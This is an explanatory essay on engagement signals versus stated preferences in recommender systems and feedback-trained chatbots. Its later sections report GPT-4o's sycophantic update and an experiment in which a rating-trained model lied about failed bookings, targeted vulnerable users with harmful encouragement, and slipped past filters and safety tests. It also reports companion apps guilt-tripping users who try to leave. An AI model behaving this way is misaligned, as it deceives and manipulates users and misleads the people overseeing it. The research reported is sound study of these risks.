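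X could settle much of this with an A/B test that ignored replies when ranking posts for randomly chosen users. If replies are the cause, the values expressed in those users' feeds should move closer to the users' own.

### Before and after reading

Asking people about single items can show when their preferences change. In the 2018 laboratory study *Between Clicks and Satisfaction*, Hongyu Lu, Min Zhang and Shaoping Ma had people read news on phones and asked what they thought of articles before reading them, just afterward and at the end of the task. Opinions changed often, and the changes depended heavily on the quality of the article. Clicks were a poor indicator of which articles people ended up liking.

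Some behavioural data is still useful, though. Dwell time and reading speed helped predict whether someone had liked an article she clicked on. When the researchers replaced raw clicks with those predictions, they got a better estimate of people's satisfaction with the whole list of articles than the click-through rate gave.

Users' answers can also distinguish between activities that a company would combine when measuring time spent. For *Reflect, not Regret* (2021), Hyunsung Cho and colleagues tracked which features people used within apps such as Instagram and YouTube and asked how much they regretted using them. They reported that regret varied widely within a single app and was higher for browsing recommended posts than for messaging friends. The sample was small, and regret partly depends on what people think they ought to regret, but the study suggests that overuse estimated for a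 whole app may be concentrated in its feeds.

#### Two questions with different answers

People's answers also depend on the question they are asked. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, a 2023 study, compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted to read with ones based on what they ideally wanted to read. In the paper's example, someone is tempted by a sensational opinion piece but would ideally want even-handed political reporting.

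People were more likely to choose items that matched their actual wants, and they enjoyed them more. But when the items matched their ideals, people felt afterwards that their time had been better spent, found the recommendations more helpful, and were more willing to pay for the service and to use it again.

So a company that surveyed people about enjoyment would have confirmed what the clicks showed, while one that asked about time well spent would have reached the opposite conclusion. Both questions are reasonable. Enjoyment is closer to what neuroscientists call "liking", and time well spent is closer to reflective value. Saying that you would use a service again is only a stated preference, so it would be useful to know whether people actually return more often to one that follows their ideals.

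#### Stated interests and news clicks

Many services ask new users to choose topics. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) compared these choices with behaviour in a mobile news app, using logs from January to June 2026 with 1,583 user profiles and 17,512 clicks. The topics people selected matched the topics they clicked on better than chance, but covered only part of what they read most.

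The app's recommendations did not closely match users' clicks either. In 11.3% of cases, the list recommended to a user on a given day contained the article she clicked, compared with 9.1% for lists drawn at random from that day's pool of recommended articles. Most clicks came through other routes, such as headlines, notifications and search. A click on a breaking story that the app pushed to everyone's phone is weak evidence that the reader had ever cared about the topic.

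People's clicks were also concentrated on fewer topics than the articles recommended to them were. Park measures concentration by squaring each topic's share and adding the results, so reading only about politics scores 1 and reading evenly across four topics scores 0.25. After adjusting for people clicking on far fewer articles than they are offered, clicks scored 0.082 higher than recommendations among the 251 users with the most complete records.

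It is hard to tell from this whether people are less curious than they claim. Ticking "science" when setting up an app takes little effort, while reading about it takes ten minutes that could be spent on the football results. But topics are also very broad, so someone can be sincerely interested in science and find nothing appealing in that section this week. The logs also don't record how long people read. Users could revise their topics later, so some of the agreement may come from people updating their profiles to fit their habits.

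### Using a product and wishing it did not exist

All of these questions assume that the platform exists. In a 2023 working paper, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues asked American college students whether they would prefer that nobody around them used the app at all, which no log of behaviour could show.

The researchers first asked how much students would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students stayed. Users wanted an average of $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. By the usual economic measure, both apps were worth a good deal to their users. The researchers then asked about a deactivation that would include the other students at the university. On average, users would have *paid* $28 to have everyone, themselves included, leave TikTok, and $10 to have everyone leave Instagram.

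The two answers are consistent. At a concert where everyone is standing, a man who would rather sit has to stand to see the stage, though he would happily pay a little for everyone to sit down. Similarly, a student may spend an hour a day on Instagram because her friends arrange to meet there. That hour shows that she is better off using Instagram than being the only one who doesn't, but not that she is better off than she would be if nobody used it.

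This also affects the payments described earlier. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people how much they would want to be paid to give up Facebook, everyone else stayed on it, so part of the amount may have been compensation for being left out.

The participants were students, who probably depend on these apps more than most people do. They may also underestimate how much they would miss, because a campus without TikTok is hard to imagine. However, in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people who had left Facebook for four weeks wanted less money to do it again, which suggests that people don't generally underestimate the loss. The students' answers are also of limited use for ranking, because they concern whether the app should exist. A student who would like to abolish TikTok may still have clear preferences about which videos she sees while it is there.

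### The case for behaviour over words

Many engineers trust users' behaviour more than their answers, and their favourite example is Netflix, which replaced its five-star ratings with a thumbs up or down in 2017. Todd Yellin, then its vice-president of product, explained that people rated serious documentaries higher than the silly films they watched far more often. In tests, users also gave about three times as many ratings with thumbs as with stars.

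Star ratings evidently predicted viewing poorly, but that is a defect only if ratings should predict viewing, which is the question at issue. Someone can give a documentary five stars and spend the evening on a comedy, and both choices can be sincere. Netflix kept asking people for their opinions, but with a simpler question. A single thumb couldn't distinguish loving a title from liking it, although five-star ratings had carried some information about that difference, so in 2022 Netflix added a double thumbs up for titles that people loved.

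#### Do people only report their aspirations?

The more general worry is that people describe the person they would like to be, but their answers are less high-minded than this suggests. The two film studies fit the worry, and so do the topics that readers tick and don't read. However, people in the Twitter audit kept almost all of the hostility towards their opponents. Tom Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by engagement*, similarly reports from inside the industry that platforms got mixed results when they asked users directly what they wanted, and that users often preferred "sensitive" content, which includes nudity, bad language and very partisan politics.

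Aspirations can also be useful to know. The readers who got what they ideally wanted said afterwards that their time had been better spent, and they were then judging what they had read rather than their self-image.

#### Do too few people answer?

Most people ignore surveys, and those who respond may differ from those who don't. Suppose that 1,000 people see a post and half of them are pleased with it. If 2% of the pleased and 1% of the displeased answer a survey, the company gets ten good ratings and five bad ones, and concludes that two-thirds of people were pleased.

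This is a serious problem, but likes and replies have it too, and time spent is the only signal that covers nearly everyone. In the X study, 1,023 people made only those 961 likes, reposts and replies in 31,536 views, or about one for every 33 views.

Whether a company has enough survey answers depends on what it needs them for. With 1,730 surveys, Milli and colleagues could detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations between two rankings, and any large platform could collect that many in a day. But a company that wants to score every post for every user will have answers for almost none of those pairs. Companies such as Meta therefore train models to predict what people would have said, as the section "Ways to correct the measure" explains. Those predictions are noisier than predictions of clicks.

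#### Does wording decide the answer?

The wording of a question can change the answer, as the difference between enjoyment and time well spent shows. The question in the Twitter audit is also open to interpretation, since "tweets like" this one could mean tweets on the same subject, by the same author or in the same tone. The researchers had first asked whether the tweet made the reader angry and, if it was political, whether it attacked one side. Someone who has just reported that a tweet made her angry may be less willing to say that she wants more like it. The order was the same for both feeds, so it can't explain the difference between them by itself, but it may have made that difference larger.

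People can say whether they want a post in front of them, but they have little chance of knowing what an algorithm did with thousands of posts they never saw. In the study by Epstein and colleagues, users believed that the values X promoted slightly matched their own, with correlations of 0.16 for Republicans and 0.03 for Democrats. The measured correlations were −0.04 and −0.23.

Just as the wording of a question affects survey answers, autoplay and a post's position on the page affect the behaviour that a platform records. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025) separates whether a preference is stated or inferred from whether the person was acting deliberately or on impulse. Someone who taps the third face on a satisfaction survey to make it go away has stated a preference on impulse. That is probably weaker evidence than the choice of someone who compares several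 videos and picks one, which is deliberate even though the preference is inferred.

### Where answers and engagement agree

For much of what people see, engagement agrees with what they say they want. People in the Twitter audit slightly preferred the ranked non-political tweets to the chronological ones. Likes and reposts on X matched people's values, for both Democrats and Republicans. The Integrity Institute's *Ranking by Engagement*, a version of Cunningham's essay, adds that people with engagement-ranked feeds keep returning to a platform more than people with chronological feeds. These results would not occur if engagement reflected only weakness and irritation.

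Users' answers and their clicks differ over content that promises more than it delivers. According to Cunningham, the most appealing content is often the most disappointing, and low-quality posts tend to reduce retention even though people click on them. Surveys after reading and retention tests should therefore both indicate a weaker preference for such content than clicks do. Both may agree with clicks on sensitive content, which often raises engagement and retention together and which many users say they want. Any case for showing less of it therefore has to rest on something other than those users' preferences, such as harm to other people.

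Political content is harder to classify. Users wanted the political tweets that Twitter's ranking chose less than the ones they would have seen without it. But attacks on their political opponents were about as common among the tweets they said they wanted as among those the ranking chose. Since a reply may be friendly or hostile, a company that can ask each user only a few questions a month will learn more by asking about political posts they replied to than about holiday photos they liked.

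## How the system changes the behaviour it learns from

People who click on a feed or answer a survey about it are responding to items that a recommender system has already chosen for them. The system can affect their behaviour in three ways. People can only engage with items they see. Features such as autoplay can keep them watching even when the content is no better. Months of use may also change their habits or what they like. A model that learns from the logs can treat any of these effects as a preference people had all along.

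### Two equally liked videos drift apart

Suppose 10% of viewers would click on either of two new videos. The system shows each video 100 times, and by chance A gets 12 clicks and B gets 8. In every later round, the system has 200 showings to assign and gives them all to the video with the higher estimated click rate. If A gets the expected number of clicks from then on, the figures develop like this:

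| | A: showings | A: clicks | A: estimated rate | B: showings | B: clicks | B: estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 100 | 12 | 12% | 100 | 8 | 8% |
| After 1 more round | 300 | 32 | 10.7% | 100 | 8 | 8% |
| After 10 more rounds | 2,100 | 212 | 10.1% | 100 | 8 | 8% |

The system had overestimated video A, and it corrects this error as it shows A more. It had also underestimated video B, but retraining can't correct that error because nobody sees B again, so the new data contain nothing about it. After ten rounds, A has 26 times as many clicks as B, though people like the two videos equally.

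Engineers can reduce this problem by showing some items at random. If the system assigns a tenth of each round's showings by coin toss, B gets ten more showings per round. Its estimated rate rises to about 9% after 10 rounds and 9.8% after 100. But if B really is worse, random showings give some people a worse video.

The drift can also involve other people's clicks. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) models a platform that ranks news by adding up clicks and a weighted number of likes and shares. In the model, people click more on items near the top, and those with extreme views are more likely to like or share what they read. Suppose a moderate article has 100 clicks and 5 shares, and an extreme one has 80 clicks and 20 shares. If a share counts as much as a click, the moderate article leads by 105 to 100. If a share counts as five clicks, the extreme one leads by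 180 to 125. The extreme article then moves to the top, where it gets more clicks from people who just start at the top of the page.

### Separating appeal from promotion

Ordinary logs make it hard to tell how much of a film's audience came from its appeal and how much from its promotion. A recommender shows a film mainly to people who would probably like it, so they would watch it more than other people would even if the recommendation had no effect.

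Randomly choosing who gets a recommendation separates its effect from the appeal of the content. Suppose the system picks 2,000 people who seem likely to enjoy a film and recommends it to a randomly chosen half. If 30 people in that half watch it, and 16 in the other half find and watch it on their own, the film's appeal accounts for 16 views per thousand people and the recommendation for another 14.

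In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) modelled the viewing choices of about 2 million American Netflix users across 7,000 titles. In their model, the chance that someone watches a title on a given day depends on how well it suits her, judging from what she has watched before, and on whether Netflix recommends it. The boost from a recommendation varies by title and by the title's place on the homepage.

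The researchers based their main estimates on recommendations that had not been randomly assigned. They assumed that, after their model accounted for what Netflix's system knew about the user and the title, the remaining differences in exposure were as good as random. This is plausible because Netflix deliberately varies some recommendations to learn from the results. The researchers also checked the model against an experiment. For five weeks, Netflix showed certain kinds of title more often and others less often to eight randomly chosen groups of about a million users each. The model's predictions of what people would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with what they actually switched to.

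The results divide the effect of a recommendation into parts. These invented numbers of viewers have roughly the proportions that Zielnicki and colleagues found:

| | Without the recommendation | With the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 average users | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 users the system would choose | 16 | 30 |

There are 29 more viewers among chosen users with a recommendation (30) than among average users without one (1). Selection accounts for 15 of these, because the chosen users were already more likely to watch. Exposure, the effect of a recommendation on an average user, accounts for 2. Targeting accounts for the other 12, because a recommendation has more effect on people whom the title suits. In the study, selection explained 51.3% of the difference, exposure 6.8% and targeting 41.9%.

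So nearly half of the chosen users who watched would not have done so without the recommendation. Some of them may have loved the film but would not otherwise have heard of it, while others may have watched it only because it was in front of them. The boost in the model covers both cases, so it doesn't show that these users had no real preference for the film. The researchers decline to say how much users benefit.

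Exposure seems to affect what Netflix users watch more than whether they watch. The model predicts that replacing the current recommendations with random ones would reduce engagement by only 16%. But Netflix users can search for a title or resume a series. TikTok users depend far more on the system's choices. According to iPhone in Canada's *Study Reveals TikTok Algorithm Fuels Compulsive Viewing* (2025), a Washington Post analysis of users' logs found that about 90% of what they saw came from the algorithm's suggestions and 10% from creators they followed.

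Even a perfect experiment of this kind separates a title's appeal only from the effect of its *current* promotion. The Netflix model estimates a person's tastes from everything she has watched, and earlier recommendations influenced what she watched.

#### Do popular titles keep getting more popular?

Better recommenders can make viewing less concentrated on the biggest hits, which might not be expected if small early leads always grew. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) found this in an experiment with more than 8.5 million Netflix subscribers, reported in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*. For 60 days in early 2025, some subscribers kept an old version of the recommender while the others received every improvement. The improvements increased total viewing and shifted it from the most popular titles to moderately popular ones.

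According to the researchers, a recommender falls back on hits when it has too little data about a lesser-known title, and a better system needs less data to find the right audience. This suggests that video B's fate isn't inevitable. But the most obscure titles, which have the least data, gained very little. Both versions of the recommender in the experiment had also learned from years of earlier recommendations, so comparing them can't show how much those recommendations had already influenced which titles became hits. Netflix employees wrote both of the company's studies, with a paid contractor as a co-author of the earlier one.

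### Autoplay and endless scrolling

When an episode ends on Netflix, the next one starts after about five seconds unless the viewer intervenes or has turned autoplay off. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) tested how much viewing this adds. In the summer of 2023, 38 American users turned autoplay off for 10 to 17 days, while 38 others left it on. A browser extension checked the setting. Participants then requested their Netflix viewing records, which also covered the six months before the experiment.

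| | Average before the experiment | Effect of turning autoplay off |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing per day | about 50 minutes | 21 minutes less |
| Length of a session | 56 minutes | 17.6 minutes shorter |
| Pause between videos in a session | about 1 minute | 24 seconds longer |
| Time between sessions | about 18 hours | no clear effect |

Daily viewing rose in both groups, perhaps because taking part made people think about Netflix more. It rose much less in the group without autoplay, and the 21 minutes are the difference between the two increases.

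Both groups had the same catalogue, and a viewer only had to press a button to start the next episode. Someone who badly wanted to know how the story continued would have pressed it, so the lost viewing was probably of episodes that people only slightly wanted to watch. Some of those episodes may otherwise have played while the person was asleep, since several participants said they fell asleep to Netflix.

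The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Each group had only 38 people, so a few who happened to start a long series could have changed the averages noticeably. The participants were also fairly heavy users, and having to change the setting may have made them think about how much they watched.

Participants had mixed opinions of autoplay. Before the experiment, 95% felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix and 84% thought they watched a reasonable amount. But 62% disagreed with statements in favour of autoplay, even though they all had it on. Afterwards, participants were divided over whether its convenience was worth the extra viewing.

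In an earlier survey of 120 American YouTube users, *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (Lukoff, Liao and colleagues, 2021) found that autoplay and recommendations reduced people's sense of control the most, while search and playlists supported it. In design sessions with 13 people, participants who had a specific purpose in mind preferred interfaces that gave them more control, so autoplay may still suit someone who just wants to relax.

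#### TikTok's endless feed

TikTok combines short videos, endless scrolling and personal recommendations, so the effect of any one feature is harder to isolate. Foster School of Business' *We've Long Suspected TikTok Was Stealing Our Sleep. Now There's Proof* describes a study by Uttara Ananthakrishnan and Saharsh Agarwal, who used phone records from before and after nearly 7,000 Americans installed the app. Among roughly the heaviest tenth of users, who spent more than 30 minutes a day on TikTok, total screen time rose by 221 minutes a week, even though they spent less time on other apps.

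They also picked up their phones less often than before. Research on "wanting" suggests that urges affect how often people visit more than how long they view. If so, TikTok seems to add time mainly by keeping people there once they have opened it. The longest screen-off period of the day, which the researchers used as a measure of sleep, shrank by about 35 minutes a week.

The study divided users by how much they used TikTok *after* installing it, which makes cause harder to establish. A man who loses his job in the same month may spend more time on his phone, and become a heavy TikTok user, because he is out of work. We also can't tell how much of the increase came from the endless feed and how much from videos that people liked better than what they were doing before.

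#### The European Commission's findings

On 6 February 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok's design breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's view that endless scrolling could put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

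According to Help Net Security's *TikTok under EU pressure to change its addictive algorithm* (2026), the European Commission concluded that TikTok hadn't properly assessed the risks of endless scrolling, autoplay and its recommendations, and that people could easily dismiss its screen-time tools. The Commission suggested gradually disabling endless scroll, introducing breaks at night and changing the recommender. If it confirms the findings, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

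A further preliminary finding, on 6 November 2026, concerned exposure to repeated recommendations of similar videos, such as those about sadness, isolation or body image, based on what a person watched before (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). Someone who lingers on one such video may get many more.

Neither finding is a final decision. Both concern the legal question of whether TikTok adequately assessed and reduced certain risks. Even a final decision against the company wouldn't establish how many minutes of viewing people would rather have avoided.

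### Why a system might gain from changing people's tastes

Autoplay affects how long someone watches tonight. A recommender could also affect what they want to watch next month, and rewarding it for long-term engagement may create an incentive to do so.

Suppose a woman likes documentaries and watches them for 20 minutes a day. She doesn't much like celebrity gossip and would watch it for only 15. But after ten days of gossip she would acquire a taste for it and watch for 30 minutes a day. A system that maximises each day's viewing separately shows her documentaries, because 20 is more than 15. Over 30 days, documentaries would bring 600 minutes, while gossip would bring 150 in the first ten days and 600 in the next twenty, or 750. A system that maximises viewing over the month would therefore show her gossip and change her taste. It can do this without any concept of taste, as long as it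 learns that a certain sequence of recommendations leads to more viewing later.

Looking only one day ahead may not be enough to prevent a system from changing its users' behaviour, as David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike argued in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They simulated learning systems rewarded only for immediate results. When an outer process repeatedly copied the most successful systems, some began to change their surroundings in ways that increased their later rewards. As a remedy, they proposed rotating systems between groups of users so that no system benefits from the changes it caused.

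A company could create the same incentive by accident if it tried several short-sighted ranking models for six months and kept whichever ended with the most viewing. One of them might happen to show the woman gossip and win. Long comparisons are otherwise useful because they reveal damage that a two-week test would miss, but they can't distinguish users who stay because the service has become better for them from users whose tastes have changed to suit the service.

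*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2022) describes simulations in which a recommender trained for long-term engagement moved users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. The paper proposes using past data to predict how a new recommender would change people's preferences, then penalising changes that go too far beyond a range the designers consider safe. In the simulations, a recommender trained with this penalty avoided such manipulation and still produced engagement.

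These results depend on simulated users whose tastes change with what they see. The results show that a system could exploit such people, but not how easily real people's tastes change.

#### Which preferences to serve

Suppose the woman's taste does change. To decide whether a month of gossip was good for her, we need to choose which of her preferences to judge it by. Say a day of documentaries is worth 3 to her at the start and a day of gossip is worth 1, but after ten days of gossip, each further day of it is worth 5.

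- *Her preferences at the start.* Documentaries win by 90 to 30. But the same rule would stop a recommender from introducing someone to opera if she had to hear several before she liked it.
- *Her preferences on each day.* Gossip wins, because 10 × 1 + 20 × 5 = 110 and documentaries give 90. This rule rewards the system for changing her.
- *Her preferences at the end.* If the system has succeeded in changing them, it wins here too.
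- *No influence at all.* Hardly any feed could satisfy this rule, since a month of documentaries may also affect what she likes.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what a system should aim for. They found that each either allowed influence that people would object to or was too cautious to be useful. The problem also applies to chatbots (see "Chatbots that learn from users' reactions").

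To conclude that 110 is better than 90 in the example, we have to assume that a 5 for the woman who has come to love gossip means more than a 3 for the same woman when she loved documentaries. Her longer viewing doesn't show that this is true. The same problem arose in comparing Ana and Ben, except that here we are comparing one person at two different times.

One could instead ask whether the woman wanted her taste to change. Someone who signs up for an opera course wants that, but few people open an app hoping to become more interested in celebrities. The timing of the question matters, though, because once she enjoys gossip, she may well approve of having learned to enjoy it.

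### How much people change in practice

Experiments have mostly found small effects on political opinions. Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) built a video site that resembled YouTube and used real YouTube videos and recommendations. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, they made the recommendations more one-sided or more balanced. Even large changes to the recommendations had only limited effects on people's views about policy. But the exposure was brief, so the experiments can't rule out a change over months or years.

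In an experiment on Facebook before the 2020 American election, people with the algorithmic feed spent more time on the platform and pressed "like" more than those with a chronological feed, but their political attitudes did not change significantly over three months. Germano and colleagues, who summarise the experiment, suggest that changing everyone's feed could still have larger effects than changing a few people's. In survey data from Italy and the United States, they found that people who relied on the internet, and particularly on Facebook, for political information became more likely to report extreme views after Facebook's 2018 ranking change. However, those people had chosen their own news sources, so something other than the ranking change may have affected them differently from the comparison group.

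In the seven-week experiment on X described in the previous section, switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made some opinions more conservative, but switching the algorithm off did not produce a comparable change in the other direction. This is probably because people began following conservative activists while the algorithm was on and kept following them afterwards. A chronological feed can therefore reflect earlier recommendations as well as people's own choices. The Twitter audit used a chronological feed as its baseline, so earlier recommendations may already have influenced that baseline.

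Opinions are also only a rough proxy for tastes. A man's views on the minimum wage can stay the same while he comes to like videos about restoring old tools.

#### TikTok use over the first months

*Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues, 2024) used records from 347 TikTok users, who had seen 9.2 million videos. The time they spent on TikTok per day doubled after 80 days. UW News (2024) reports a somewhat smaller rise, from 29 minutes on the first day to 50 on the 120th. The share of videos that people watched to the end stayed at around 45%.

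The simplest explanation for the rise would be that TikTok learned what people liked. People did press "like" more often over time, which fits this explanation. We might also expect them to finish a larger share of the videos, but that share stayed constant. This could still hide an improvement if the videos were getting longer. Habit is another possible explanation, since the bonus experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggested that social media use is habit-forming.

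The rise may also be partly due to who took part. People who tried TikTok for a week and deleted it were unlikely to volunteer, so the records mostly come from people who kept using it. Zannettou and colleagues had no comparison group and can't separate these explanations with their data.

A platform could run an experiment to test whether early personalisation changes people's habits or tastes. It could give randomly chosen new users a feed without personal recommendations for three months, while other new users get a personalised one, and then use the same recommendation system for everyone. If the first group still watched less once its recommendations had caught up, early personalisation had probably changed people's habits or tastes. If the two groups soon watched for equally long, the second group's extra time had mainly reflected what was on the screen.

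### Users who train their feeds

Users can also try to change the system. Sarah Cen, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* with a music player they had built. They told some participants that the algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes, and others that it relied mainly on listening time. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as the second. The researchers assigned the messages at random, so the participants' taste in music can't explain the difference.

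Nearly half of the participants said they also adapted their behaviour on real platforms. Some ignored things they liked so that they wouldn't be shown too much similar content. A person might skip a song she loves because she wants to hear it once a week instead of every morning. If a recommender treats that skip as dislike, it makes a mistake that correcting for duration or position would not fix.

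#### How far ahead a user has to think

To train a feed, a person has to pass up some things she would enjoy now. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) calculates how much foresight this requires. As in the two-self model, a considered self decides whether to start an item, and an impulsive self decides how long to stay. The system's objective is to maximise total viewing.

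Suppose a woman uses a music service at work. Each recommendation of calm music is worth 3 to her. Songs by her favourite singer are worth 2.7 because they distract her, but once she starts on them she listens twice as long. Most other users prefer the singer, so the system begins with those songs. It keeps recommending them if she accepts, but if she refuses the first one, it infers that she prefers calm music and switches to that.

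Over *n* recommendations, accepting the singer's songs gives her 2.7 × *n*. Refusing the first gives her nothing at once and then 3 × (*n* − 1). The two are equal when *n* is 10, so refusing is worthwhile only if she looks more than ten recommendations ahead. In general, with *r* for the value of each kind of item, she has to look further ahead than

*r*(better) / (*r*(better) − *r*(tempting)).

If the singer's songs were worth only 1.5 to her, she would need to look two recommendations ahead. Steering the feed is therefore hardest when the tempting item is nearly as good as the better one. In that case she also loses the least per song by not steering, although the losses add up over time.

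A button for showing disinterest makes this easier, even if the slight annoyance of pressing it subtracts, say, 0.15 from the value she gets. She can now tell the system what she wants without refusing every song by the singer. She still has to accept fewer than half of them. They hold her twice as long, so the system would otherwise gain by continuing to offer them. If she accepts just under half, the first recommendation gives her about 0.5 × 2.7 − 0.15 = 1.2 on average, instead of nothing. Steering then becomes worthwhile after 6 recommendations instead of 10.

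Shirali assumes that users know how much they value each item and that the system interprets their strategy perfectly. On a real service, the system may draw the wrong conclusion when a user refuses one song, so she may need to refuse many. She may also not know which signals count. X has published its weights, so a user can learn from them that a reply counts as much as ten likes and decide to stop arguing with posts that annoy her. Her replies would then be better evidence of what she wants to see, but replies from users who hadn't read the weights would mean the same as before.

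## Chatbots that learn from users' reactions

Training a chatbot on people's reactions changes the content itself, because the chatbot writes its own replies, whereas a recommender system usually chooses among items that somebody else made.

### How ratings and visits enter the training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. Engineers take a model that has already learned from large amounts of text and train it to imitate good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals are used to rate them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. The signals can reflect whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. Their relative weights affect how the model behaves, much as the weights in a ranking score affect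 what appears in a feed.

Users' reactions can influence a chatbot during training and when a company chooses which version to launch. In training, the company can treat replies that got a thumbs-up as examples to follow and those that got a thumbs-down as examples to avoid. It could reward long conversations or next-day visits in the same way. To choose between two finished versions, it runs an A/B test and launches the one users prefer. OpenAI's tests use thumbs ratings, side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use. If one version flatters people and they rate it higher, the test will favour that version even if no engineer intended the flattery.

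*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons why companies want to train on users' feedback: it costs nothing to collect, it fits their commercial interests, and it helps tailor replies to each person.

Tailoring also lets a chatbot influence its ratings more than a feed can. Suppose a man is thinking of leaving his job to open a kite shop. A feed can only offer him existing videos about small businesses, whose creators had to guess what would appeal to viewers like him. A chatbot can praise his particular plan, bring up the quarrel with his manager that he mentioned last week, and try a different approach if he hesitates. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid raters who judge its answers. Users, however, reveal a lot about themselves as they talk,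 so a model trained on their ratings can learn which replies work on which kind of person.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it put pleasing people ahead of honesty. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

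OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, published on 2 May, said that the update had combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

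In an invented example, the primary signal gives an honest reply about the kite shop 8 points and a flattering one 5, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If ratings have 20% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher, by 7.4 to 5.8. If they have 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 7 to 6.5. The order changes once ratings have more than about 43% of the weight, so a modest adjustment near that point could change the model's behaviour abruptly.

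The two accounts don't fully explain what was new about the ratings. The first describes them as a regular part of how OpenAI teaches its models, and the second as an additional reward signal in this update. Both could be true if earlier training had used the ratings differently. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison of the model with and without the new signal, so we don't know how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

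Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests found no serious problem, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. The small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' response and launched the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

A thumbs-up avoids some of the problems of watch time, such as duration bias, but people can give one within seconds, before acting on the advice. The man may press thumbs-up on Monday and find out a year later that the town didn't need a kite shop. The A/B test couldn't correct this error because it relied on similar short-term reactions.

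OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before launches, take hands-on testing more seriously, and block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even if the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This is a better target but harder to measure, since someone who loses money on a kite shop may never connect the loss with a chatbot reply that encouraged the idea.

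### An experiment with simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when training on users' feedback goes further. They started with a small, safety-trained language model. Other language models simulated the users and rated its replies. The researchers retrained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

When all the simulated users gave ratings that rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned such behaviour within a few rounds. It encouraged people to follow harmful impulses and agreed with extreme political views. In another setting, it was supposed to book travel, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and gave better ratings in the short term when told that the booking had succeeded, so the model learned to lie.

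Most real people wouldn't reward harmful advice, so the researchers also ran tests in a therapy-like setting where only some users were vulnerable to it. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from what it knew about their character and gave them harmful encouragement, while behaving appropriately with the rest. This would barely change an average, and someone who inspected 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

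The safeguards worked only in part:

- *Adding safety examples to the training data.* This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when such examples made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was.
- *Having another model filter out harmful conversations.* This often reduced the harm. But in the booking task, the model stopped lying about successful bookings and learned to talk people out of travelling instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.
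- *Running standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.* These often showed little or no change after the harmful training. With only 2% of users vulnerable, the difference from the original model disappeared.

The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in real products. The researchers designed the simulated users to be exploitable, and they describe one of their four settings as unrealistic. They also rewarded reactions within conversations of one or two exchanges. When they tried as many as ten steps, training became unstable and didn't produce significantly more harm. The results are therefore limited evidence about a chatbot rewarded for bringing people back next month, although such a system could have the incentive, described in the previous section, to change people's preferences.

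### Companion apps that prolong a goodbye

Some chatbots are sold as friends or romantic partners. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what these chatbots do when a user says goodbye. This moment is revealing because the user has just stated a preference for leaving.

The researchers had the language model GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly with an app and then said goodbye, 200 times for each of six apps. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to these goodbyes used an emotional tactic to keep the conversation going, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at a secret. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, never used these tactics.

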